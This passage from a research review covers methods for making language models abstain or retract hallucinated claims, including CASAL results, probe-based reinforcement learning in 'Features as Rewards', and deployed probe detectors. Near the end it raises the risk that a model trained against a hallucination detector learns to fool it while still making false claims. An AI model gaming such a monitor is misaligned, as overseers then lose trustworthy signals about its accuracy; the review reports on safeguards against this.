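On PopQA, CASAL reduced the share of unknown questions that the model tried to answer from 74.4 to 23.4 per cent. Refusals on known questions hardly changed, going from 18.2 to 19.1 per cent, but accuracy on them fell from 91.1 to 84.3 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced attempts on unknown questions almost as much, to 24.0 per cent. CASAL's main advantage was that it did at least as well with 640 training examples as the standard methods did with 12,800.

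Yang and colleagues also trained the model on TriviaQA and tested it on Ferrando and colleagues' questions. The share of unknown questions it attempted fell from 50.7 to 11.7 per cent, which suggests that the model learned more than a list of questions to avoid. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the starting rate and accuracy match those listed for a different test set.

Questions the model answered correctly four to six times out of ten belong to neither group, so these results provide little evidence about half-known facts. An, Lou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Purging the Gray Zone* that labels near this boundary are noisy and cause models trained on them to abstain or hallucinate too often.

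In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train Gemma 3 12B by reinforcement learning. One probe finds factual claims in a long answer, and another estimates whether each is false. The model then decides whether to keep, retract or correct each suspect claim. Other probes score the retraction or correction, and that score forms part of the reward.

With the probes also running at test time and choosing the best of 32 proposed changes, the final system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations. Prasad and colleagues divide this reduction into three parts:

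- 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 points came from placing the retractions and corrections in the answer, which made the text that followed more accurate.
- 13 points came from the retractions and corrections themselves.

Most of the gain depends on keeping the probes running. The reduction was 31 per cent when the model continued from text without the changes, and the untrained model did about as well with the same monitor and inserted changes.

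The monitor caught 56 per cent of the hallucinations, and 85 per cent of the claims it flagged were false. The model corrected 22 per cent of the hallucinations the monitor caught, retracted 36 per cent and handled the other 42 per cent badly. Without inserted changes, the trained model averaged 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not simply avoid making claims.

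Goodfire, the interpretability company where the researchers work, reports no degradation on standard benchmarks. Most scores barely changed, but the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

Computing the rewards cost about $3,800 over 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini 2.5 Pro check the claims with web search. Gemini also labeled the probes' training data and graded the final results, so any consistent errors would affect both.

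A model trained against a detector may learn to fool it while still making false claims. To reduce this risk, Prasad and colleagues computed the rewards from the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. They found no sign of evasion but say that longer training might produce it.

### Use in deployed systems

No public report seems to describe an entity familiarity signal controlling a widely used assistant. The closest example is OpenInterp's *FabricationGuard*, a public demonstration that runs a probe on Qwen3.6-27B. It gives each prompt a risk score from 0 to 1 and flags scores above 0.684. Users can choose to see only the score, get a warning, or have the program replace a risky answer with a statement of uncertainty.

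vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes HaluGate, another kind of detector, built for production, that looks for claims in an answer that the information supplied to the model doesn't support. It could catch a wrong birthday for a footballer if a search had returned the right one, but it doesn't measure the model's familiarity with the footballer.
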